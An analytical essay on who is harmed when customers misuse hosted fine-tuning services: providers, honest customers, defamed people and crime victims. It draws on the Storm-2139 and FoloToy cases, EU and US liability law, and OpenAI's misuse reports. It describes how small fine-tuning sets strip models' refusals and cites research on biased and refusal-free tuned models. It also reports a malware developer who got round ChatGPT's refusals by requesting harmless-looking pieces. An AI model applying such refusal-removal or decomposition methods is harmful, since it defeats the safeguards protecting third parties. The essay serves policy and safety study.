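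Both positions have trouble with particular cases, such as a researcher who removes a model's refusals, measures the result, publishes it and harms nobody. Pelrine and colleagues roughly fit this description, as do Qi and colleagues, who told OpenAI what they had found before they published. If only people count, the researcher has done no harm and probably some good. On the security view, the researcher has carried out a successful attack, which sounds harsh, particularly as OpenAI gave both teams free credits for using its models. Research credits aren't permission to break the policy, but they do raise the question of consent. NIST's definition doesn't mention consent, though a company that hires someone to break into its systems isn't the victim of an attack.

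A criminal who uploads the same file gets an identical tuned model, with the same mean of 4.6 and the same 80.8%. If only harm to people counts, the harm starts when the first fraudulent message reaches somebody, and there is no victim if the police arrest the criminal the day after the training job. This seems to leave out that, for that one day, OpenAI was unknowingly running a model that would help with fraud, despite having tried to prevent this. The security view counts that day as harm, but it also treats the criminal and the researcher alike, so it can't explain why almost everyone would worry far more about the criminal.

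It is better to start with the provider than with its usage policy, because a policy has no interests that misuse could harm. The provider wants to decide what its own computers produce, and it loses some of that control to both the researcher and the criminal. This loss is real but fairly small on its own. The criminal's case is serious mostly because it endangers people other than the provider.

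A provider can lose some control over its model even when no one means to break a rule. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on two popular collections of harmless instructions, the kind of data a well-meaning business might use. The share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. Such a customer isn't an attacker under NIST's definition, which requires intent, but the provider still loses the same kind of control over the model as it would to an attacker, though less of it.

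A provider usually can't tell a researcher from a criminal or a careless business, so it will respond to all of them in the same way. This is partly why it would treat every breach as serious.

### What honest customers pay

Screening is the most obvious response, but it requires the provider or its software to inspect what customers upload. Qi and colleagues note that this raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. A law firm, for example, may want to train a model on its own case notes because nobody outside the firm has seen them.

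Screening also produces false alarms, which can far outnumber the attackers caught when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 files, ten of them hostile, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly stops 1% of the honest ones. It then blocks about 100 honest customers, roughly eleven for each attacker caught. (These numbers are invented, and the real proportion of hostile files could be far lower, which would make the ratio worse.) The honest users are numerous. According to davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini alone.

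A provider could instead add its own safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, to every customer's training file. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with 100 harmful ones to train GPT-3.5, the share of worst-rated answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With one of the harmless collections, 500 safety examples lowered it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. An honest customer would also get a model trained partly on examples the provider chose. Qi and colleagues didn't determine how this affects quality on the customer's own task.

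Identity checks would make it easier to trace a customer who breaches the policy, and might deter some attackers, but they wouldn't change what a model learns from a training file. A criminal could still pass with stolen papers, and the checks might shut out students or small firms that lack the right documents.

The bluntest measure is to limit who can fine-tune, or which models they can use. OpenAI's wind-down of its fine-tuning service gives some idea of how such limits affect customers, although OpenAI gives no safety reason for it, so it shouldn't count as a response to misuse. In the developers' thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the customer who worried about wasted money also complained that few models were left to experiment with. A provider that restricted fine-tuning because of attackers would impose the same losses on customers who had followed the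 rules.

In January 2024 Stanford HAI reported that no existing mitigation could guarantee to prevent harmful customisation, so these measures would burden honest customers in return for only partial protection. The attacker creates the need for some response, but the provider decides whether customers face a quick automated test or a month of paperwork.

Some of the checks also help the customers who are subject to them. Pelrine and colleagues give the example of Bob, who fine-tunes GPT-4 on harmless data for a harmless product. The training accidentally weakens the model's refusals, and Bob doesn't notice. Alice, a drug smuggler, finds his product and uses it to plan her next trip across the border. A safety test of the fine-tuned model might have delayed Bob's launch, but it could also have warned him about the weakened refusals before Alice used the product.

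## The provider's reputation and legal exposure

After a breach, a provider may lose its customers' trust as well as control of its model, and a court or regulator may hold it responsible. There is no well-documented case of a hostile fine-tuning customer causing this kind of harm. The closest evidence comes from two events in which outsiders misused OpenAI's models or a business built a careless product on them. There is no sign that anyone had fine-tuned the model in either event.

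### What Microsoft says it lost

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls their group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group found customers' credentials exposed publicly online, used them to get into AI services, and resold the access with instructions for making illicit images.

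The credentials were API keys, 52-character strings that identify a paying customer. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used the keys to send requests to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The group used DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. DALL·E was a finished model, and the group didn't need to train one.

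Microsoft describes losses to several parties:

| Who lost something | What they lost, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Months of work by staff and outside lawyers, the value of the stolen service, capacity on its computers, goodwill, and the standing of its trademark |
| Customers whose keys the group stole | Usage they had paid for, which the group drained from their accounts |
| Celebrities | Control over their own likeness, which the group put into intimate images |
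| Other AI companies and their customers | Apparently, Google credentials, which one defendant had a special tool for using |
| Microsoft's lawyers | Privacy, after group members posted their personal details and some photographs online |

The first two rows overlap. Microsoft counts the stolen usage as its own loss and also says that customers paid for it, but they can't both have borne the full cost. The customers bore it unless Microsoft refunded them.

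The complaint contains few figures and no estimate of Microsoft's total loss. Microsoft puts its costs at "well over" $5,000, but $5,000 is just the minimum for this kind of claim under the main US hacking law. Microsoft also asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its technical protections. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of two claims, but a plaintiff can claim these sums instead of proving an actual loss.

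Microsoft bases its claim of reputational harm on a hidden label that Azure adds to each image to help people trace where it came from. The label includes Microsoft's trademark, and Microsoft argues that this linked its name to abusive images and could make people think it had approved them. But the group's software could also remove the label and insert its own, and an image without Microsoft's label wouldn't have pointed to the company. Microsoft left the amount of this damage to be proven at trial.

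Three of the defendants got into the service but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms. Their access did some harm to Microsoft and its customers, but it produced no abusive pictures of anyone.

If a hostile fine-tuning customer pays the bill, no other customer's account is drained, and the provider can't easily claim that a stranger broke in, so it would have to rely more on its contract. There would still be the cost of an investigation and the harm to anyone targeted with the model's output.

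### The teddy bear and the headlines

On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group tested several toys with chatbots inside, including Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although its owner could pick another model on a website.

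In its default setting, Kumma told the testers where to look for knives, pills and matches. It also discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself, in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. The testers were adults, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The tests don't establish that any child heard such material from the bear, though a child could have.

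OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, and FoloToy took its AI toys off sale. The company's toy bear was soon back on sale, according to an AFP report that Malay Mail (2025) carried on 28 November. Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy had changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

The headlines mostly linked the harm to the bear or its maker. Of eight headlines from that November, four named neither company, among them CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). Two named only the toymaker: The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* and Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale following its brief foray*. The other two mentioned OpenAI or its model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* presented OpenAI as the company dealing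 with the problem. The Register called the bear "GPT-4o-powered" in a headline quoted in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*.

Eight headlines are a small sample, and readers who read past the headline usually saw OpenAI's name. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* described the bear as powered by ChatGPT just below the headline.

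OpenAI also got blamed for something its model hadn't done. Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but the bear was running a model from the French company Mistral when Murray and colleagues recorded them. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes those instructions to GPT-4o. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) included the match-lighting advice as background to OpenAI's decision to suspend FoloToy, without mentioning Mistral.

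Guo, Tang and Huang (2025) predict in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* that this kind of misplaced blame will be normal, though they didn't test the prediction. They imagine an attacker who operates or hijacks a service that passes questions on to ChatGPT, and who inserts racist abuse into the answers. A user posts a screenshot, and people blame OpenAI without considering that an intermediary might have tampered with the answer. The prediction fits the match-lighting mix-up better than it fits the headlines, perhaps because the imaginary user thinks the product is ChatGPT, while Kumma was sold under FoloToy's brand. If so, a provider has more to fear from a hostile customer who advertises a tuned model as "GPT-4" than from one who gives it a new name.

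Later coverage criticized OpenAI more harshly, but for its own conduct. Futurism reported in late November that FoloToy's website was offering OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models, so the suspension appeared to be over already. In March 2026 PIRG published a second report, on how AI companies vet the developers who use their models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have lied about the model or opened a new account under another name.

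### Is the provider responsible for everything a tuned model writes?

Technical papers on harmful fine-tuning often assume that the provider is legally liable for a customer's misuse. In *Surgery*, a paper proposing a safer training method, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that a hosted service places "complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider", and warn of legal liability if the provider fails. They cite three research papers for this warning, but no statute or court decision.

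It is mostly the provider who can act against misuse, since a person who receives a threatening letter from a tuned model can neither inspect the model nor switch it off. But calling the provider's responsibility "complete" leaves out the customer, who chose the examples and, in the hostile case, wanted the harm. It would also make providers answerable for something they can't reliably prevent, since Liu and colleagues call the performance of earlier defences far from satisfactory.

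The party best placed to prevent a harm is not necessarily legally liable for it. A landlord may be the only person who can fix a building's front door, but whether the landlord owes money after a burglary depends on the lease, the local law and what the landlord knew.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that these providers must document their models and give information to certain users. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it and keep it secure.

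A business that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but rarely does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) apply this status only when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, in a passage quoted by PYMNTS. To meet that test, the modification must use more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

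A standard estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Suppose a provider trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. A customer then uploads 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens. This takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly one part in 330,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

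Customers of closed models usually don't know how much computation the original took, so the guidelines set their threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the same figures. A customer who exceeds the threshold has to meet the duties only for the modification.

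The Commission chose a high threshold deliberately. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small changes shouldn't bring unduly heavy obligations. That makes sense for a company teaching a model its house style, but computation is a poor measure of what a hostile customer does. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals with ten examples, which is about as far below the threshold as a modification can get.

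*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion". A regulator may therefore have a little room to argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, even below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* weighs against this argument because it limits the rule to exceptional cases, which it identifies as those above the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the guidelines as non-binding, though they will guide enforcement.

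With a hosted service, it is unclear whether the customer or the provider modifies the model, because the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training. The answer may make little practical difference. Orrick reads the guidelines as treating the original provider's own changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that counts as the modifier remains the provider of the same model. If the customer counts as the modifier, the change is almost certainly too small to make it a provider. Either way, the original provider keeps its duties for the base model, and nobody acquires new ones for the tuned version.

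The provider's duties to document, evaluate and secure a model fall far short of the complete responsibility that Liu and colleagues describe, because they don't require it to pay compensation for everything a customer's version writes. The customer must also obey other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules if the training file contains personal information. National law mainly governs compensation, and it is changing. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and can make the makers of components liable as well as the makers of finished products.

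Williams and colleagues think this leaves a gap, and that rules for the original developers will have to fill most of it, for example by requiring them to restrict some modifications. Regulating customers directly would be hard because there are so many, and they may know too little about the base model to test it properly. But developers can't foresee every modification, and strict rules could push them to forbid harmless ones. Williams and colleagues would therefore reserve direct duties for customers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

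### American courts and providers' contracts

In the United States, the provider's liability depends mostly on state negligence and product liability law. A base model inside a customer's product looks something like a component. Under a common rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective.

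In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim of this sort proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The plaintiff, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, had sued both that company and Google. She could pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

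The emphasis on participation matters for fine-tuning because training a special version of a model for a customer weakens a company's argument that it took no part in designing the customer's product, even if the process is automatic and no employee looks at the training file. A company that only sells access to a standard model has a fairly good argument that it took no part.

A provider could argue that a customer's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. American courts often accept this argument when nobody could have foreseen the crime. But a provider would struggle to call the crime unforeseeable, because researchers have been publishing experiments on harmful fine-tuning since 2023.

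The provider might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. A customer's training file fits that description, but the tuned model composes new sentences from it on the provider's computers, so the protection looks doubtful.

Providers use contracts to move some of this risk to customers. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 required customers to indemnify it (cover its losses) if a third party sued over the customer's application or over a use that broke the agreement. Landymore reports that OpenAI likewise says toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe and away from unsuitable content.

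A contract like this works well against an established company but badly against a criminal. It binds only the provider and the customer, so it doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the provider. The provider then has to recover the money from the customer, who may have signed up under a false name, live abroad or have no money. The defendants Microsoft named were in four jurisdictions, and identifying them took months of investigation.

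The promise also means less if the provider never asks what the customer is building. When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Of the five companies they tried, only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Google's terms forbid using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys marketed as running on them.

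### Measuring a lost reputation

A reputation is an asset because people act on it. Customers buy from a company they trust, and regulators may give it the benefit of the doubt. Measuring a loss of reputation requires estimating what customers and regulators would have done if the incident hadn't happened.

One approach is to compare the provider with a similar company that had no incident. If P is the provider's number of new customers each week and R is the rival's, the estimated effect is

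(P after − P before) − (R after − R before).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the provider's weekly figure drops from 1,000 to 940 while the rival's drops from 1,000 to 980. Of the provider's loss of 60, 20 probably reflects a slow month for everyone, so the incident accounts for about 40. This estimate will be off if the incident affects the rival too. A scandal about AI toys might put people off both companies, which would hide part of the loss, or send the provider's customers to the rival, which would exaggerate it.

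An experiment could test more directly whether people blame the provider. Researchers could show everyone the same conversation with a talking bear, tell a random half that the bear runs on GPT-4o, and ask everyone how much they trust OpenAI. If trust is lower in the half told about GPT-4o, then naming the model reduced it. Researchers could also tell another group that a customer had tampered with the model, to measure how much of the blame that explanation removes.

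Neither event has been studied this carefully. In its complaint, Microsoft asserts a loss of goodwill but doesn't quantify it, and the coverage of Kumma shows which names appeared but not what readers concluded. The effect might even have been positive in places, since Microsoft could present itself as pursuing criminals and OpenAI as the company that stepped in. A bad enough incident could plausibly hurt a provider's reputation, but any estimate of the loss would be a guess.

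### Does it make sense to call the provider a victim?

One objection to counting damage to the provider's reputation and its legal exposure as harms is that doing so draws attention away from the people who were hurt. Microsoft's lawsuit partly supports this objection. The celebrities in the images probably suffered the most personal harm in the case, but they aren't parties to it. All seven of Microsoft's claims concern its own computers, software, trademark, business or contracts, and any damages would go to Microsoft.

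There are decent reasons for this. Microsoft says it left out the celebrities' names to protect their privacy, and kept the images out of its filings to keep them from spreading further. A company generally has to sue over its own losses. Microsoft also had the logs and lawyers to trace the group, which someone who finds a fake picture of themselves online usually doesn't. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, which presumably prevented some further images but did nothing about those already in circulation.

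The objection is stronger when the provider helped cause the problem. Murray and colleagues point out that in August 2025, three months before the report on Kumma, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Kumma gave its worst answers in long conversations. OpenAI also barred children under 13 from its own chatbot while selling the underlying models to toymakers. FoloToy broke OpenAI's rules, so in a sense it wronged OpenAI, but OpenAI had supplied a model with a known weakness to a maker of children's toys.

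How much a provider can blame the customer for damage to its reputation also depends on whether the damaging belief is true. If people think Microsoft approved of abusive images because its trademark was attached to them, they are mistaken, and Microsoft has a fair complaint against whoever misled them. But a provider whose reputation suffers because people learn that it sells access to almost anyone with a credit card can't blame all of the loss on the customer, even if it loses just as much business.

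## People outside the service who are reached by harmful outputs

A tuned model can harm people who have no dealings with the provider or the customer. It may spread lies about them or help someone commit a crime against them. Researchers have measured how a tuned model writes about a named politician, and how well one performs tasks related to serious crimes. Neither experiment counted people who were hurt.

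### A chatbot hostile to Hillary Clinton

Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to be biased against Hillary Clinton, whom they chose because she is politically prominent and earlier information campaigns had targeted her. Each training file contained 15, 30 or 60 questions about Clinton, with answers that attacked her and endorsed any conspiracy theory the question mentioned.

To test the models, the researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions about Clinton. Most were neutral or invited praise, such as what had motivated her to enter politics, which books she had written and how her career had been groundbreaking for women. Only two raised a controversy directly, one about the attack on American diplomats in Benghazi and one about her emails. The researchers asked each tuned model and untuned GPT-4 the questions. A newer version of GPT-4, also untuned, then rated each answer as positive,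 neutral or negative towards her.

| Model | Negative answers (of 20) | Neutral answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Tuned with 15 hostile examples | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Tuned with 30 hostile examples | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned with 60 hostile examples | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The models with 30 and 60 examples differ by one answer, which probably means nothing. The step from 15 examples to 30 is much bigger, from six negative answers to all 20.

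The 15-example model might be more useful to a propagandist because it is harder to detect. It gave 12 positive answers, one fewer than untuned GPT-4. Someone who asked it three of the questions at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no negative answers. Standard tests wouldn't have exposed the tuning either. The 30-example model scored 83.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 82.2% for untuned GPT-4.

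The team repeated the exercise with 30 examples hostile to Donald Trump and got a model that criticised Trump and praised Clinton. This shows that the method isn't specific to Clinton, but the team published sample answers from that model without ratings, so readers can't tell how strong the effect was.

The ratings also measure tone rather than accuracy, so they don't show how much of the output was false. Finding that out would require checking each claim. In one published answer, the 60-example model blamed Clinton for inadequate security in Benghazi, which is a disputed claim about events, and accused her of "total disregard for the rule of law", which is closer to an insult. The researchers never offered the chatbot to the public, so it is unlikely to have harmed Clinton.

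### The person disparaged and the readers misled

In a story Pelrine and colleagues wrote for general readers, Alice wants to damage Clinton's reputation, so she builds an app called PoliticsBot and advertises it as impartial. Bob, an innocent user, asks the app about Clinton and is deceived by its biased answer.

The app misinforms Bob, who may vote differently as a result. Clinton loses standing with everyone who believes the app, so her loss grows with its audience, while Bob's doesn't. If Bob already believed the worst about her, the app could misinform him further without doing her much more harm. Outputs can also harm the people they depict without deceiving the audience. People who saw the celebrity images in the Storm-2139 case may have known they were fake, but the images still violated the people in them.

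Some falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, mislead readers without defaming anyone. Pelrine and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4 on 20 conspiracy theories and asked it open-ended questions about them. Its answers were truthful 6.6% of the time, compared with 100% for untuned GPT-4. The rate was the same for five theories that were not in its training data, but rose to 60–65% when the questions were worded differently from those in the training file. Along with the flat-Earth claim, the training set included the claim that the Rothschilds control the world's economies, which slanders a real family as well as misleading readers.

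Bob and Clinton need different remedies. A label saying that the chatbot is biased might protect Bob. Clinton needs a correction that reaches the people who believed the chatbot, and as a politician she has a fair chance of getting one, because she can answer in public and reporters will cover it. A schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft has no such platform, and may never find out why the neighbours have stopped talking to them.

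The experiment doesn't show that the attack would work as well against the teacher. GPT-4's training data already contained a great deal about Clinton, including her opponents' claims about her, and a few examples may have been enough to make the model repeat them. The training data would contain nothing about the teacher, so the customer would probably have to supply the whole story.

Defamation law protects some of these people. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. That is usually difficult, but a customer who wrote dozens of false answers and uploaded them has left good evidence of intent on the provider's computers. The law generally doesn't cover opinions, however hostile, and much of what the Clinton chatbot wrote was opinion.

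### Training a model for biology and hacking

When a model assists a crime, the victim may lose money or, in the worst case, their life. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

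Removing the refusals worked almost completely. The tuned model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On average, it did about as well as o3 on four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The paper's abstract reports only that the tuned model underperforms o3, which is slightly more reassuring than the full results.

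Among the open-weight models, tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. But Wallace and colleagues didn't tune the rival models, so some of that lead may come from the extra training.

The training improved hacking performance very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking test, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores.

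According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was therefore evaluating its own model, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated it, for example because they used small training sets and fairly basic tools.

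All of these results measure capability. Most of the test tasks were harmless in themselves, like spotting an error that someone had planted in a lab procedure, and the study didn't test whether novices with the model could do more than novices without it. To get from a test score to people harmed, one would need something like

expected harm = n × Δp × d,

where n is the number of people who attempt the crime, Δp is how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and d is the number of people hurt by each success. The study bears on Δp, and only loosely, since an attacker who has no laboratory or gets arrested gains nothing from a better-informed model. It doesn't estimate n or d.

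The hacking results are also out of date as a guide to open-weight models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla had published security fixes for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered them to users, and the model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

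### Subtracting what the attacker could have done anyway

An attacker who can't use a hosted service may be able to download an open-weight model and tune that. Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem, since gpt-oss was joining other open-weight models that attackers could already use. They gave particular weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability compared with existing technology. Applied to a fine-tuning service, the calculation is

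added harm = harm done with the hosted service − harm done with the best open-weight model the attacker could tune alone.

Suppose a fraudster sends messages to 100,000 people (all numbers here are invented). If the fraudster writes the messages with a model tuned on a hosted service, 300 people are persuaded to send $1,000 each, for a total of $300,000. With an open-weight model tuned at home, the messages would have been slightly clumsier and 240 people would have sent $1,000 each, for a total of $240,000. Use of the service therefore added 60 victims and $60,000 in losses.

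Suppose a fraudster uses a model fine-tuned on the service to take $1,000 from each of 300 people, and would have taken it from an estimated 240 of them without the service. The difference of 60 estimates how many of these frauds would have been prevented if the service hadn't existed. All 300 people are still victims of the fraudster, and nobody can say which 60 would otherwise have kept their money.

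The size of the added harm depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a general-ability score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

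The gap seems to be wider in hacking. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That summer, the UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Some of the gap may be deliberate. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. A score for general ability could easily miss such a change.

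These figures probably overstate the advantage of a fine-tuning service, because they compare open-weight models with the best closed models on sale, and customers can't tune most of those. An open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December matches the best closed models of about 1 September 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku are much older. An attacker who tuned one of them would probably start with a weaker model than the best open-weight one, and the added harm could be zero or negative. The most likely exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google opened to tuning in November 2026.

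### Skill, hardware and records

One reply is that most criminals could not tune the best open-weight model alone. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same base as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, and training needs more. A lone fraudster would have to rent a lot of hardware or settle for a smaller model. By contrast, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals for less than 20 cents on a hosted service, where the training ran on OpenAI's computers.

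This is a good point about attackers who want to teach a model something new. It is weaker for those who only want a model that doesn't refuse, because they may not have to tune anything. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Some models hardly need such changes. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers also don't need their own hardware to run open-weight models, since other companies host them. At advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

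The other reply favours the hosted service, because the provider has the training file and the payment details, and may have a log of the customer's requests. It can close the account and give the police what it knows. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses, permanently, the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. So a criminal who chooses a hosted service takes an avoidable risk of being caught, and those who are caught may do less damage than they would have done with a published model on their own computer.

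The same invented fraud shows how much these replies can matter. Suppose that without AI, the fraudster's own messages would have fooled 100 people.

| Fraudster (all numbers invented) | Victims if the service is available | Victims if it isn't | Added by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tune an open-weight model; the provider never notices | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Can't use an open-weight model at all; the provider never notices | 300 | 100 | 200 |
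| Can tune one; the provider cuts them off a third of the way through, and they give up | 100 | 240 | −140 |
| Can tune one; the provider cuts them off a third of the way through, and they finish with the open-weight model | 260 | 240 | 20 |

The service causes the most harm when the customer misusing it is unskilled and nobody is monitoring them. If the provider catches a skilled fraudster early and the fraudster gives up, the service has protected people, though criminals may not give up so easily. The estimate of added harm therefore depends at least as much on who the customers are and how closely the provider monitors them as on a gap of three or six months between models.

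Using the subtraction as an excuse also creates a problem. If two hosted services and an open-weight model are all equally useful to a fraudster, each company can truthfully say that its product adds nothing, because the fraudster would use one of the others, even though the victims still lose their savings. Wallace and colleagues see the same danger in open-weight releases and recommend considering absolute risk as well, because a series of models, each only marginally more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release making much difference.

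### The record of real misuse

There is no well-documented public case of a criminal using a hosted fine-tuning service to hurt someone. Providers have published many cases of other misuse. OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many operations run through ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and several of those operations had clear third-party victims.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the case closest to the Clinton chatbot. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that was generating comments critical of Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. The comments attacked her, as the chatbot in the experiment attacked Clinton, and misled the people who read them. Nothing suggests that the account's owner needed a fine-tuned model for this.

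Other cases involved crimes against people or companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users got help from ChatGPT with phishing and malware. In August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, who had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to*).

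A Russian propaganda campaign in October 2026 aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators set up a fake research organisation and hired local people to work for it. According to OpenAI, the employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind the organisation. They were also victims, though the campaign was neither about them nor aimed at them.

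One malware case suggests that criminals might not bother with fine-tuning because they can work around refusals without it. ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for pieces that were not malicious in themselves and, OpenAI thinks, probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI has also found that attackers often use several companies' models at once, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes them switching between models at different points in an operation. Someone whom one model refuses can therefore easily try another.

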